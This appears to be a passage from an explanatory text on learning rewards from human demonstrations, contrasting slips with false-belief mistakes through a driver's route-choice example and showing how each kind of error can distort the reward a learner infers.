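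The paper mainly aims to learn good policies from few demonstrations, and its two algorithms beat the other methods in six of nine tests on simulated robots. It leaves choosing a suitable assumption for biased people to future work. If a person has false beliefs, a high λ would turn those beliefs into rewards.

### Confusing slips and mistakes

Suppose the driver wrongly believes that the mountain road is open 75% of the time. The road then seems worth 7.5 to them, so they take it. A learner that allows for slips but not false beliefs may treat a single trip as a wrong turn. It then keeps the right reward and would take the valley road itself, which is what the driver would want if they knew the odds. If the driver takes the mountain road every day, the learner can no longer explain the trips as slips, so it concludes that getting through is worth more than 12. A robot that plans with this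 reward will repeat the driver's mistake.

If mistakes are occasional, the learner may instead raise its estimate of the slip rate and so give less weight to deliberate choices. For the two-key operator, raising the estimated slip rate from 1% to 10% cuts the chance that a recorded press of the right key was intended from 92% to 50%. The learner may then mistake real but unusual preferences for accidents.

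Treating a slip as a mistake can distort the inferred reward in the other direction. Suppose a driver who knows the true odds accidentally misses the turn for the valley road, and the learner infers that the driver believes the mountain road is open 75% of the time. Later the driver has a flight to catch and takes the mountain road on purpose. This choice shows that getting through is worth more than 12 that day, but the learner still assumes the false belief and infers only that it is worth more than 8. Because the learner attributes part of the choice to optimism about the road, it can underestimate the urgency and might send the driver by the valley road, causing them to miss the flight.

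People's next actions can help to separate the two errors. Norman notes that people catch many slips as they make them, whereas someone acting on a false belief has no reason to stop until the result surprises them. A mistake is also likely to recur in the same situation until the person learns better. But neither clue is reliable for slips caused by habit. The driver who forgot the fish did not notice until they got home, and could easily forget it again next week.
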